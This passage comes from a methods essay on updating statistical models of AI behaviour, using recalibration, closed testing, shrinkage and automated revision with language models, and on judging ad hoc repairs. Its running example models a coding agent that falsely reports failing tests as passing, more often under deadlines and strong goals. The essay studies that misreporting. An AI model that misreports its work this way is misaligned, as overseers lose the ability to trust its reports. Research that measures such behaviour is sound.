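A hidden variable needs several responses per case, because one response isn't enough to separate the variable from noise. The greater danger is that the variable explains too much. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single hidden number can reproduce any behaviour if the curves connecting it to the responses are flexible enough, so they require the chance of acting to rise steadily with the degree of belief. A curve for an observed factor needs data across the factor's whole range, and its shape beyond that range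 is a guess.

**Replacing the structure** means changing how the model's parts combine. For example, a new equation might set the rate of false reports equal to the chance that the agent notices a failing test multiplied by the chance that it hides a failure it has noticed. To fit this equation, researchers would need to read the transcripts and record whether the agent noticed the failure. Because the old weights have no counterpart in the new equation, researchers would also have to repeat the tests that the old equation passed.

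### The candidate changes in X

The next table shows how many false reports in 200 runs each change predicts in X. The last column gives the deviance, a measure of misfit. It is twice the amount by which the prediction's log-likelihood falls below that of the best possible fit, which gives each condition its own observed rate. A log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that an equation assigns to all the results.

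| Change | Neither | Deadline only | Strong goal only | Both | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 8 | 10 | 22 | 26 | |
| Keep the equation | 9.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 75.5 | 92.7 |
| Shift by −0.98 | 3.7 | 15.5 | 9.7 | 37.1 | 23.0 |
| Rescale (a = −1.75, c = 0.41) | 9.7 | 17.2 | 14.3 | 24.8 | 8.2 |
| Re-estimate all weights | 8.1 | 9.9 | 21.9 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Remove the deadline effect | 9.5 | 9.5 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 0.7 |

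The shift matches the total of 66 false reports and greatly reduces the deviance, but it makes the two predictions that were right wrong. With only a strong goal, the agent filed 22 false reports. The old equation predicted 23.8, while the shifted equation predicts 9.7. Researchers who looked only at the average rate in X would think the shift had solved the problem.

Removing the deadline effect changes only one number in the model, yet the model then predicts every count to within three reports. But this change, like the shift, may be right only for X. Applying the shift everywhere would lower the predicted rate in the original environments from 4.7% to 1.8% when neither factor is present.

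### Closed testing

Vergouwe and colleagues propose a rule for deciding how much of an equation to change. Researchers choose a significance level, usually 5%, then compare full re-estimation with each simpler option in turn.

1. Compare the re-estimated equation with the old one. If it does not fit significantly better, keep the old equation.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the shifted equation. If it does not fit significantly better, adopt the shift.
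3. Otherwise, compare it with the rescaled equation. If it does not fit significantly better, adopt the rescaling. If it does, adopt the re-estimated equation.

Each comparison uses the difference between the two equations' deviances. If the simpler equation is adequate, this difference roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom equal the number of additional parameters estimated in the re-estimated equation. For an equation with p weights and an intercept, that number is p + 1 in the first step, p in the second and p − 1 in the third.

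The order of the comparisons limits false alarms. If the old equation is right, researchers will change it only if step 1 wrongly rejects it, which should happen about 5% of the time. Testing a shift, a rescaling and a re-estimation separately against the old equation would create three chances of a false alarm. In simulations by Vergouwe and colleagues, the rate of needless changes was 7% or 8% in the smallest samples and 5% or 6% in the larger ones.

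Their clearest example is an equation that uses seven predictors to identify harmless prostate cancers. Doctors had developed it with hospital patients, 20% of whom had such a cancer, and the researchers applied it to 278 men from a screening programme, 49% of whom did. The re-estimated equation fitted far better than the old one, with a difference in deviance of 326. After the old equation was shifted by 2.58 in log-odds, the difference was only 7.3, and about 7 would be expected by chance. Under the rule, the researchers therefore used the shift. The re-estimated equation's predictions would have been too extreme for new patients, with an estimated calibration slope of 0.86.

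A statistically significant result can still make little practical difference. When the rule was applied to an equation that predicts serious infections in children with fever, using data on 2,019 new patients, it selected full re-estimation. This raised AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.77 and left R squared at 0.19. The weights had probably changed, but doctors would hardly have noticed the improvement.

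In X, the equation has two weights, so the three comparisons have 3, 2 and 1 degrees of freedom. To reject the simpler options at the 5% level, the differences must exceed 7.8, 6.0 and 3.8 respectively. The actual differences are 92.6, 23.0 and 8.2, so under the rule all the simpler options are rejected and the model is fully re-estimated.

That calculation treats all 800 runs as independent. If each condition has 10 prompts with 20 runs each, the correction for repeated prompts used earlier divides the differences by 2.9, which leaves 32, 7.9 and 2.8. The last is below 3.8, so following the rule now means adopting the rescaled equation, even though it predicts 17 false reports where there were 10 and 14 where there were 22. An option may pass the test only because the data are too weak to reject it.

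The rule also has no option for changing a single weight. Removing the deadline effect fits much better than rescaling and needs fewer new numbers, but the researchers would have to add it to the list, ideally before seeing the results from X. A change suggested by the residuals has an unfair advantage when tested on the same runs.

*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends the rule to outcomes with more than two categories, which would suit an agent that can report honestly, report falsely or refuse to report. Full re-estimation then requires estimating (p + 1)(k − 1) numbers for k categories, so the coding agent's model would need six instead of three. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied the rule repeatedly as new patients arrived. Over 24 quarterly opportunities to update, the rule left the equation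 unchanged 12 times, shifted it 3 times, rescaled it 4 times and re-estimated it 5 times. A similar schedule could work for a hosted AI system that its developer changes occasionally.

### Shrinkage and partial pooling

Closed testing forces a choice between keeping an old weight and discarding it. Shrinkage is a compromise, in which researchers estimate the weights from the new data but add a penalty for moving far from the old ones. They choose the weights that minimise

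deviance / 2 + Σ (w − w_old)² / (2τ²)

where τ is the size of change they consider plausible. For a single weight, the result is approximately an average:

w = k × w_new + (1 − k) × w_old, with k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the estimate from the new data. In X, the new estimate of the deadline weight is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.26, and the old weight is 1.5. If τ is 0.5, then k is 0.79 and the compromise is about 0.5. With a tenth as many runs, the standard error would be 0.82 and k would be 0.27, so the same estimate of 0.2 would lower the weight only to about 1.15. The old evidence therefore counts for less as the new evidence grows, without a sudden switch at a significance level.

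Shrinkage may matter more than the choice of updating method. In the prostate simulations of Vergouwe and colleagues, with five cases of the outcome for every weight, the mean squared error of the coefficients was 8.0 after full re-estimation and 1.0 after closed testing. Shrinking the coefficients reduced these errors to 0.4 and 0.01. Full re-estimation with shrinkage was more accurate than closed testing without it, and the same was true in their other two examples. But all these simulations favour caution, because the starting equation was correct and any change to it was a mistake. In X, where the old deadline weight is badly wrong, strong shrinkage would preserve the error.

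Partial pooling extends the idea to many environments at once. Each environment e has its own deadline weight, and the weights come from a common distribution:

w_e ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Researchers estimate the average μ and the spread τ from the data. When τ is zero, all environments have the same weight, and when τ is very large, each environment keeps its own estimate. For values in between, estimates for environments with few runs move towards the average more than estimates for environments with many.

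The method also gives a forecast for a new environment that better reflects the uncertainty. If the average weight is 1.5 and the spread is 1.3, about two-thirds of new environments should have deadline weights between 0.2 and 2.8. With the baseline fixed at −3.0, those weights give rates of false reports under a deadline from 6% to 45%. A result of 5% would fall just below this range, so it would not be very surprising.

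The spread is hard to estimate because the estimate's precision depends on the number of environments and hardly improves with more runs in each. Suppose three environments have weights of 0.2, 1.5 and 2.8, all measured precisely. The estimated spread is 1.3, but its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 8.2. With 11 environments and the same estimate, the interval would still be 0.9 to 2.3. Järviniemi and colleagues, who had 11 environments, kept the weights the same across environments whenever they pooled the environments.

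Partial pooling also treats differences between environments as random, so it is most useful while researchers don't know what causes them. If distant deadlines have less effect than near ones, researchers could predict which environments will have low weights by adding the deadline's distance to the model as a factor. From the estimated spread of the weights alone, they could tell only that some environments will have low ones.

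Vergouwe and colleagues designed their rule mainly for people who have an old equation but not the data behind it. When the old data are available, they suggest analysing the old and new data together to see how much the predictors' effects differ. Researchers who study AI systems usually still have their old runs, so they should probably consider partial pooling before closed testing.

### Why stepwise search misleads

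The methods so far use a short list of changes in a fixed order. In a stepwise search, researchers instead look through many possible changes, make the one that improves the fit most, and repeat. Psychologists have long done this with structural equation models, which are sets of equations linking hidden variables, such as attitudes, to questionnaire answers and to one another. When such a model fits badly, researchers can use standard statistics to see how much each missing link would improve the fit, and keep adding links until the fit is acceptable.

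Cribbie (2000) argues that changes made this way provide no substantive evidence that the resulting model is valid, and that the risk of error depends on how many changes researchers make. The studies cited in support include one by MacCallum, Roznowski and Necowitz (1992), who drew repeated samples from two large datasets and modified an initial model to fit each sample. The modifications could differ greatly between samples, and the results of cross-validation, in which researchers test a modified model on other data, could be erratic. MacCallum and colleagues recommended specifying several alternative models in advance and comparing those instead.

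Such searches are unstable because they involve many tests. A behavioural model with 12 factors has 66 possible two-way interactions. If none is real and researchers test each at the 5% level, they should expect about three false discoveries. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 97%.

Researchers can also reach different equations when the missing effects are real. Suppose two missing interactions have true sizes of 3.0 and 2.5 standard errors. Sampling noise will make the smaller one look larger in more than a third of samples, so researchers with different samples will often add different terms first. Each addition changes the estimates for the remaining candidates, so the researchers' equations can differ more with every step.

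### When stepwise work is defensible

*Can specification searches be useful for hypothesis generation?* (2010) accepts that specification searches are too unreliable to support strong conclusions, but its analysis of computer-generated data indicates that the results can be reliable enough for exploration in well-designed studies. On this view, a search is a reasonable way to find a change worth testing.

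Closed testing is also a stepwise method, but it avoids the worst problems because it makes at most three comparisons in an order fixed beforehand. Researchers can do the same with extensions. If they name three plausible interactions before the test in X, the chance of at least one false discovery is 14% instead of 97%. However, a short list may leave out the true cause.

Retesting helps even after a wide search. About three false interactions are expected among 66, and each has only about a one in twenty chance of passing another 5% test on fresh runs. In the Moral Machine study, Agrawal and colleagues added terms over several rounds, which looks much like a stepwise search. Their preregistered experiments with new participants make some of those terms more credible than a good fit could.

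### A second hidden variable that added nothing

Smolin and Wilder tested two larger changes to their own behavioural model. In their main equation, each prompt j that asks for a decision has its own intercept and slope, and one hidden number z, the degree of belief, determines the chance of acting:

log-odds of acting = α_j + β_j logit(z)

One change added a second hidden number, in case the language models' decisions depended on something besides their belief about the case:

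log-odds of acting = α_j + β_j1 logit(z₁) + β_j2 logit(z₂)

β_j1 had to be positive, so a stronger belief still made action more likely, but β_j2 could have either sign. The distribution of the hidden numbers also became more complicated, with 49 values to estimate instead of 7. The other change kept one hidden number but replaced the straight line with a rising curve made of straight pieces joined at fixed points.

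The researchers fitted both versions to all 27 combinations of nine language models and three domains. For each new case, they hid one of the 16 responses and predicted it from the other 15. Both versions predicted almost exactly as well as the original, so the researchers kept the simpler equation. This is good evidence for the small revision, because the larger versions were tested and predicted no better.

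The comparison covered new cases in familiar domains, with prompts whose intercepts and slopes the researchers had already fitted, so it doesn't show whether a second hidden variable would have helped with new framings. A smaller change looks more promising for those. A separate intercept might be enough to account for the weaker models' reluctance to accept bets, but estimating it would require some responses to bets, so the framing would no longer be new.

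For the strongest language models, the researchers could have used a simpler procedure. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that they got from all the other responses together.

### Frozen and refitted predictors

Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, compared unchanged equations with refitted ones for predicting the opinions of language-model agents. Groups of agents debate a statement, such as whether shops should have to accept cash. Each agent agrees or disagrees, sees some information about the others, and may change its opinion every round. A logistic equation predicts each agent's next opinion from its current opinion, its starting opinion, the round number and the group's average opinion. Larger versions add the opinions of the agent's neighbours in a network and opinions from earlier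 rounds.

Itkin scored the equations in two ways. Log loss measures how well an equation predicts one agent's next opinion from the real history. For the group forecast, the equation generates every later opinion itself. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual group averages, which range from −1 (all disagree) to 1 (all agree).

The frozen equations came from four old statements. The refitted ones had the same form, but Itkin fitted them separately to each of 20 new statements, using one run to estimate the weights and another to choose the strength of a penalty on large weights. The table gives results for the version of the equations that leaves out neighbours and earlier rounds, in the condition where agents saw their neighbours' opinions.

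| AI system | Log loss, frozen | Log loss, refitted | Group error, frozen | Group error, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.547 | 0.223 |
| Qwen | 0.271 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.210 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.600 | 0.208 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.324 | 0.354 | 0.529 | 0.272 |

Refitting reduced the group error for all four systems, although log loss clearly improved only for Gemma. A researcher who used log loss to decide whether to refit might have kept the frozen equation for both Qwen systems and made much worse group forecasts. In a longer experiment on four familiar statements, by contrast, refitting Qwen's equation reduced log loss from 0.283 to 0.169, but the group error rose from 0.169 to 0.217. That increase could be due to chance.

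Each refitted equation used 96 opinion changes and each frozen one used 192, so the gains did not come from more data. But the refitting data came from the right statement and also from later rounds, and the comparison can't separate these two effects. Refitting also requires a run on the new statement, so it can't help with a statement that nobody has tried.

Adding earlier opinions caused a different problem. The frozen equations were fitted to runs of only three rounds, in which an agent's opinion two rounds back was always recorded as its starting opinion. The data could therefore determine only the sum of the weights on these two opinions. Equations that split the sum differently fitted equally well but could give different forecasts from the fourth round onwards, when the two opinions could differ.

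Itkin also tried a change between freezing and refitting, which kept all the old weights and added a single shift, a, to the log-odds. Itkin estimated a from the first three rounds of the run being forecast, by minimising the total log loss plus a²/2, a penalty that shrinks the shift towards zero. Itkin then used the equation to forecast rounds four to six. On 19 statements, the shift reduced the mean squared error of the version with neighbours from 0.499 to 0.028 for Gemma, but only from 0.243 to 0.200 for Qwen. With shifts estimated from other statements, Gemma's error was 0.373, so most of the improvement depended on data from the run itself.

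A much simpler equation did about as well for Gemma and far better for Qwen. It ignores the network and uses two probabilities of agreeing in the next round, one for agents that now agree and one for agents that now disagree. With these probabilities estimated from the same three rounds, the equation's error was 0.032 for Gemma and 0.017 for Qwen. Researchers usually try replacing a model's structure last, but here the replacement had fewer parameters than the original equation.

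Itkin then collected runs on 24 further statements, with the equations and comparisons fixed in advance. For Qwen, the two-probability equation again did far better than the shifted one, with an error of 0.014 against 0.144. For Gemma, the shift reduced the error by only 0.01 on the new statements, compared with 0.47 on the earlier ones, and the interval around the 0.01 included zero.

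## Letting language models propose the revisions

A language model can do the work that Agrawal and colleagues did by hand in the Moral Machine study. It reads the behavioural model's code and a list of its failures, then writes a new version. Psychologists built nearly all such systems, to model human behaviour. Their methods of proposing and scoring revisions also work for AI systems, where testing costs far less. An AI system can answer the same prompt hundreds of times with no memory of the earlier runs, and researchers can change any detail of its situation and run it again. A new test may need only computing time, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit new participants.

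### Rewriting the code after each round of failures

*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automated the regret method from start to finish. Participants made 96 choices between two fictitious products. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew how reliable each expert was (90, 80, 70 or 60%). The researchers started from three simple strategies. "Take-the-best" follows the most reliable expert who approved only one of the products, equal weighting counts the approvals, and the weighted additive strategy weights each approval in proportion to the expert's reliability.

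1. Fit the current behavioural model to each participant's choices.
2. For every choice, compare the model's log loss with that of Centaur, a general predictor of human behaviour trained on many psychology experiments.
3. Select the choices on which the model's loss is higher by at least 0.05. This means that Centaur gave the actual choice a probability at least 5% higher, such as 73.6% against 70%.
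4. Send these choices, the model's code and brief instructions to Qwen3-32B, a language model, which writes new code.
5. Repeat with the new code, for five rounds in all.

The researchers ran the procedure ten times from each starting strategy. They scored the results with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the total log loss plus 2 for every fitted parameter. Lower is better, and random guessing on 96 choices would score 133. The final models averaged 80.72, and the best scored 71.73, slightly better than Centaur's 72.5.

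None of the revised models was tested on held-out data. The same choices were used to fit each version, identify its failures and score it. AIC penalizes extra fitted parameters but not the number of versions tried. Centaur had not been trained on these participants' data, whereas the researchers had fitted the revised models to each participant. The best model from 30 runs beat Centaur by less than one point, which is weak evidence that it would predict new choices as well as Centaur.

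The selection step can also mislead the language model. Suppose the current model correctly gives product B a 70% chance, and Centaur wrongly gives it 80%. Centaur does better whenever a participant chooses B and worse whenever a participant chooses A, so only choices of B go on the list of failures. Given that list, Qwen might raise a probability that was already right. The original method avoids this by comparing the two predictions directly, regardless of what the participant chose. Binz and colleagues suggest that more complex problems may also need positive examples.

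More encouragingly, several of the discovered models gave the most reliable expert an adjustable amount of extra weight, which lets one equation cover both take-the-best and the weighted additive strategy. However, psychologists published work connecting such strategies in 2018, so the idea may already have been in Qwen's training data.

For an AI system, averages of repeated runs can replace Centaur, but the search would still need more data than the failed test provides. In environment X, re-estimating the coding agent's three numbers already reduced the deviance to 0.0. A language model could suggest dozens of reasons why the deadline has so little effect there, but the four counts from X could not distinguish between them.

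### Programs that describe language models

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used automated revision to model the behaviour of AI systems. Four language models played rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots with exploitable habits, making 90,000 choices each. The study then used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and the system keeps those that score well. Here, programs scored well if they predicted a player's moves accurately and were simple to read.

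The resulting programs predicted moves better than a standard economic model of learning in games, and at least as well as a neural network. Differences between the programs also suggested why some players won more often. The program for people tracked only how often the opponent played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash tracked what the opponent tended to play after each of its own moves, and the one for GPT 5.1 looked back two moves.

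The search used only the odd-numbered games, and the researchers kept the even-numbered ones for evaluation. However, they ran the search three times and used the evaluation games to choose the final program, so the reported scores are probably slightly too high. They also tested the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash on games with all payoffs multiplied by ten, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. The typical probability it gave to the actual move fell from 0.491 to 0.462. Guessing gives 0.333, so the program lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. The researchers refitted its parameters to the new games, so this tested the program's structure and not a forecast made in advance.

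Wang and colleagues treat the programs only as hypotheses about how the players decide. Another reason for caution is that, in their published prompt, they ask AlphaEvolve for models of human behaviour. This may have steered it towards ideas from psychology even when the player was an AI system.

### Designing the next experiment

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoCog, which revises theories and also collects new data. It uses the same kind of product choice and keeps two rival theories at a time, each with a written description and a program. Each cycle has four stages.

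1. For each theory, a language model designs an experiment in which that theory should predict better than its rival, along with a statistic that should show the difference. AutoCog simulates both theories to check whether 25 participants would be enough to separate them.
2. AutoCog recruits 25 people online for each experiment.
3. It compares the simulated statistics with the observed ones, including those from earlier experiments. A language model then decides which theory to change, and whether to rewrite only its program or replace the whole theory.
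4. A language model writes up to ten candidates in turn, and AutoCog keeps the one that comes closest to all the results so far.

The fourth stage uses old data to decide which revisions to accept, as regret minimization does. But the next cycle tests the revised theory against experiments run after the language model wrote it.

Jagadish and colleagues tested whether the loop can discover a true theory by replacing the participants with a simulated strategy. They hid one of three textbook strategies from AutoCog and gave it the other two as starting theories. The error was the mean squared difference between the true and predicted shares of choices for product B. It averaged 0.066 for the starting theories and 0.013 for the theories AutoCog reached after five cycles. The better final theory in each run had an average error of 0.0025, but the researchers could tell which theory was better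 only because they knew the hidden strategy.

Noise damaged the explanations sooner than the predictions. When coin flips replaced half of the simulated choices, the predictions' average error was still 0.011, and it rose to 0.029 when they replaced three-quarters. Another language model rated how closely each theory's mechanism matched the hidden one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating fell from 0.70 without noise to 0.60 with half of the choices replaced and 0.53 with three-quarters replaced.

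Language models are trained on text about the textbook strategies, so the researchers also hid six unusual ones. Within five cycles, AutoCog found good matches for four of them, including repeating the previous answer and consulting the least reliable expert first. The other two, relying on the least reliable expert alone and going against the option most textbook strategies favour, were harder to match. According to Jagadish and colleagues, extending the search to 20 cycles overcame the bias towards familiar theories and produced theories that behaved more like these two strategies.

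The reported errors for the two are 0.14 and 0.21, more than twice the error for any of the other four. If these errors come from the longer runs, as the published settings suggest, those runs left a considerable bias. The simulations also had no added noise. With noisy data, more cycles would give false theories more chances to fit by luck. The bias matters for AI systems because they may follow rules that no psychologist has proposed for people, such as always choosing the first product on a page.

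The designed experiments seem to have been important. With them, AutoCog recovered the strategy of repeating the previous answer in all three runs, and the strategy of starting with the least reliable expert in two of three. With random experiments it never recovered either strategy, though it still recovered take-the-best in all three runs. A similar loop could help with the coding agent by proposing environments in which a theory about the deadline's distance and a theory about the colleague who reruns the tests predict different rates of false reports.

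AutoCog's theories also predicted human participants' choices well. In one version of the task, its best theory predicted choices from an independent 2014 study with an error of 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the best textbook strategy. In another version, where the experts gave numerical ratings, two final theories tied with errors of 0.018. In one theory, each extra point counts for less when a rating is already high, and in the other, people consider only whether a rating reaches some threshold. The researchers chose the first after noticing that the second too often predicted a nearly even split.

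They then preregistered a study with 150 new participants. When one product was one point better low on the scale and the other was one point better high on the scale, participants chose the first 58% of the time. A rule that treats all points alike predicts 50%. This is good evidence that points count for more at the low end, but it doesn't settle which of the tied theories is right, because the study compared the winner only with the textbook strategies. The threshold theory can predict the same preference if the threshold is 1, because the step from 0 to 1 then matters and the step from 4 to 5 does not.

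### Using internal activity

Several mechanisms can often explain the same choices. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) therefore added records of people thinking aloud about risky decisions to the choice data. The resulting models predicted held-out data better, and for 69.4% of participants they had a different type of structure. An AI system's written reasoning is the nearest equivalent, but Wang and colleagues point out that it does not always reflect behaviour accurately.

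Clues for revisions can also come from a language model's internal activity. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted features of the activity inside Gemma2-2B, a small language model, into 270 groups and had another language model describe what each group does. They used these descriptions to revise a behavioural model of people in the "two-step task", where each first choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and a second choice there may earn a reward. The classical model combines planning with a tendency to repeat choices that were rewarded before.

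The researchers identified participants whose choices a language model predicted better than the classical model did. They then gave GPT-5.2 the behavioural data and a summary of the internal activity linked to this advantage. GPT-5.2 proposed missing mechanisms, such as a balance between planning and habit that shifts with uncertainty, and a second agent turned them into code. For comparison, the same agents made another revision from the behavioural data alone, with the same search budget. The table gives the average AIC for participants whose data were not used in the discovery.

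| Behavioural model | Fitted numbers | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 5 | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| Revised from behaviour | 18 | 268.73 | 473.53 |
| Revised with internal activity | 24 | 262.45 | 465.95 |

Sun and colleagues used new people, but they fitted each model to all of a participant's choices and scored it on those same choices. The comparison therefore shows how well the form of each equation suits new people, but doesn't test how well the fitted models predict new choices. The result also depends heavily on AIC's penalty for extra parameters. On the first dataset, the largest model beat the classical one by 44.3 points before the penalty and 6.3 after it.

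With about 250 choices per person, a common correction for small samples would reduce that lead to about 1.2. On the second dataset, the lead would shrink less, from 12.3 to about 9.3. The researchers report no significance test and compare only one selected model from each branch, so luck in the search could explain some of the difference. Fitting the models to half of each person's choices and predicting the other half would have been a clearer test.

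The method may suit AI systems better than people. Gemma's internal activity is at best indirect evidence about how a person decides, whereas an AI system's internal activity is part of the process researchers want to describe. But only the developer can access that activity unless the system's weights are public.

### More useful revisions and more lucky ones

The main argument for automation is that it can try many ideas. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, in which one agent looks for patterns that the best current model misses and others write new models to explain them. These agents write six models per round, for up to five rounds after each experiment. With three experiments per run and three runs, this allows up to 270 candidates for one kind of task. A larger search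 is more likely to include a good revision, but the candidate with the best score is also more likely to have scored well by chance.

In one task, a listener hears a word and guesses which of several pictures the speaker means. The researchers took the best new model from each of three runs, set its parameters using earlier data and preregistered a comparison with the best starting model. In a fresh test on 1,108 people, two of the new models made significantly better predictions than the starting model, but the third did not. Without this test, the researchers could have mistaken the third for an improvement.

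Automated revisions can also contain parts that do nothing. Prystawski and colleagues removed mechanisms from the best picture-guessing model one at a time, and the first five removals hardly changed its accuracy. One of those mechanisms dealt with black-and-white pictures, although every picture in the data was in colour. Such a mechanism is harmless on familiar data, but it would affect predictions about black-and-white pictures without any evidence to support it. Further removals soon reduced accuracy, so much of the added complexity was useful.

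*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can fit well while misrepresenting the process behind the behaviour. It adds that researchers can interpret a fitted number as a trait only if they can determine that number from the behaviour. AutoCog has a related weakness, because it does not check that a theory's program matches its description. Automation could also narrow the range of ideas. Prystawski and colleagues worry that if the same few agents propose every theory, scientists will overlook alternatives that those agents rarely suggest.

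Automated revision seems worth using for AI systems, provided that the final test is kept out of the search. Its benefits depend on having many ideas and the means to test them, and new runs of an AI system for testing are cheap. The evidence for it is still narrow, since it comes mostly from short, repetitive tasks in which people choose from a few options. An agent working in a code repository has far more possible actions, and a language model might propose many more plausible but wrong explanations of what it does.

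### What to record and how to test the winner

A log that contains only the winning revision hides how much searching produced it. AutoCog records its experiments, statistics, results, verdicts and theories, which is a good start. For a behavioural model of an AI system, the log should include the following:

- the code and description of every candidate, including those that crashed or scored badly
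- the version of the language model that wrote it, with the prompt and settings
- the data that the language model had seen by then, and the data used for scoring
- every run of the whole search, including any that the researchers abandoned
- software faults and human decisions, with the reasons for the decisions

The last item is easy to neglect. In one run of Auto-Psych, a bug removed six of the eight models that should have carried over to the second experiment. In AutoCog's numerical task, the researchers, not the system, chose between the tied theories. Either event could change which revision is selected without leaving a trace in that revision's code.

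The researchers should fix the revised equation, its parameter values and the scoring method before the independent test begins. The test data must be new to both the researchers and the language model that wrote the revision. For the coding agent, this would mean having new environments built after the search ends, preferably by people who don't know which revision scored best. The researchers should also test the old equation, both unchanged and with its weights re-estimated on the data available to the search. Otherwise, an improvement that came only from newer data could look like a benefit of the new structure. The test should also include any other equation that tied for the best score.

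In their preregistered study, Prystawski and colleagues chose half of the test cases to distinguish the competing models and the other half at random. The first half helps show which model is right where they disagree, and the second shows how much the difference matters across ordinary cases. A revision to the coding agent's equation might clearly improve predictions in environments designed around distant deadlines but hardly improve them elsewhere.

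## Telling an ad hoc repair from a principled revision

Removing the deadline effect corrected the predictions in X by changing one number, but researchers can write that change down in two ways. Under repair B, deadlines do not matter in environment X. Under revision C, deadlines do not matter wherever the instructions tell the agent that someone will rerun its tests, as they do in X. The log-odds are

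B: −3.0 + 1.5 D(1 − X) + 1.0 G

C: −3.0 + 1.5 D(1 − K) + 1.0 G

Here X is 1 in environment X and 0 elsewhere, and K is 1 when the agent knows about the rerun. The three original environments had no rerun, so X and K have had the same value in every run so far, and B and C fit all the existing data equally well. Their predictions differ only in other situations. For example, in a new environment with a deadline and a rerun but no strong goal, B predicts false reports in 18.2% of runs and C predicts them in 4.7%.

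B looks like an excuse, while C looks like an explanation. Philosophers of science have long tried to define the difference, and they have identified different faults in ad hoc repairs.

### What makes a repair ad hoc

Karl Popper distrusted theories that their supporters could adjust to explain anything, such as Freudian psychoanalysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes his definition, under which a conjecture is ad hoc if someone introduces it to explain a particular difficulty but it "cannot be tested independently". A theory repaired this way has no testable consequences beyond those of the original. B comes close to this description, because it makes the same predictions as the old equation outside X and reproduces what the researchers had already seen inside X. More runs in X could still contradict B, but they would only be a held-out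 test. C could fail in any environment where someone reruns the tests.

Imre Lakatos developed Popper's approach by judging a whole series of changes. A research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters keep and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some novel fact, and empirically progressive if observations confirm such predictions. For the coding agent, the hard core might be the claim that pressures on the agent add up in log-odds, and the belt would be the list of factors and their weights. On this view, one repair like B does little harm, but if a team adds another exception after every failed environment, its programme is not progressing.

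Neptune and Vulcan, the unseen planets that astronomers proposed to defend Newton's theory, show why Lakatos needed both conditions. Both proposals were independently testable, so neither was ad hoc in Popper's sense, and both were theoretically progressive, but only Neptune existed. The Vulcan proposal had no flaw in its form that showed it was wrong, and defending it became an evasion only after searches had failed to find the planet. A reviewer who calls a revision principled is therefore saying that it deserves a test, not that it is true.

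On Jarrett Leplin's account, an ad hoc hypothesis casts suspicion on the theory it is meant to rescue. Votsis's *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within* lists Leplin's five conditions for ad hocness: experimental anomaly, justification, tentativeness, consistency and non-fundamentality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general idea as an unsupported hypothesis that covers up deep problems in a theory. This may explain why Einstein objected to the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction, the proposal that objects shrink in the direction of their motion. The proposal accounted for the failure of experiments to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, but Einstein thought the aether theory itself was at fault.

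On Leplin's view, a reviewer should ask what else the equation gets wrong. If it had also mispredicted the effect of goals in other environments where people check the agent's work, changing only the deadline weight would not fix the larger problem. The encyclopedia also counts Wolfgang Pauli's neutrino hypothesis as ad hoc in this sense. Physicists detected neutrinos in 1956, so an ad hoc hypothesis can turn out to be right. Votsis rejects Leplin's assumption that scientists share a single concept of ad hocness, and the history of such cases makes that criticism plausible.

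On other accounts, a repair is ad hoc if it fits poorly with everything else people believe. Supporters of the phlogiston theory held that burning substances release phlogiston. When experiments showed that some substances gain weight as they burn, supporters proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, although nothing else was known to have this property and many objects became lighter when burned. In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Schindler (2017) defends an account of this type, in which ad hocness is a failure of coherence.

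C also has a coherence problem. If the agent reports honestly because a colleague would catch a false report, the rerun should also have made it more honest when there was no deadline. But the two conditions without a deadline matched the old equation almost exactly. A defender of C has to explain why the rerun cancels only the deadline's effect. Perhaps a deadline makes the agent more likely to skip its own final check and guess, except when a colleague will do the check anyway. That explanation is reasonable, but it adds another assumption that needs a test.

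*On Not Counting the Cost* (2014) gives a probabilistic version of the complaint. It argues that an ad hoc rescue requires an auxiliary assumption that is improbable if the theory is true, whereas someone who rejects the theory needs no such assumption. Adopting the rescue therefore lowers the theory's probability. Suppose researchers start out 70% confident in the claim that the deadline weight of 1.5 is right except where something specific interferes. Suppose also that a failure like the one in X has a 50% chance if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the failure requires an interfering cause in X. If the researchers can offer no reason for one and give it a 5% chance, the claim's probability falls to 19% after the failure. If they have a plausible cause and give it a 30% chance, the probability falls only to 58%. People who adopt B and trust the rest of the equation as much as before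 are ignoring this drop in probability.

### Why fitting the failed cases counts for little

Philosophers distinguish accommodation, where a theory fits results that people already knew, from prediction, where it fits results that played no part in building it. Popper and Lakatos required the predicted fact to be unknown at the time. Many later philosophers required only that nobody had used it to build the theory. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades, but by this later standard it could still support general relativity if Einstein had not used it to construct the theory. Similarly, an environment that another team ran last year can be a fresh test of C, as long as its results did not influence the choice of C.

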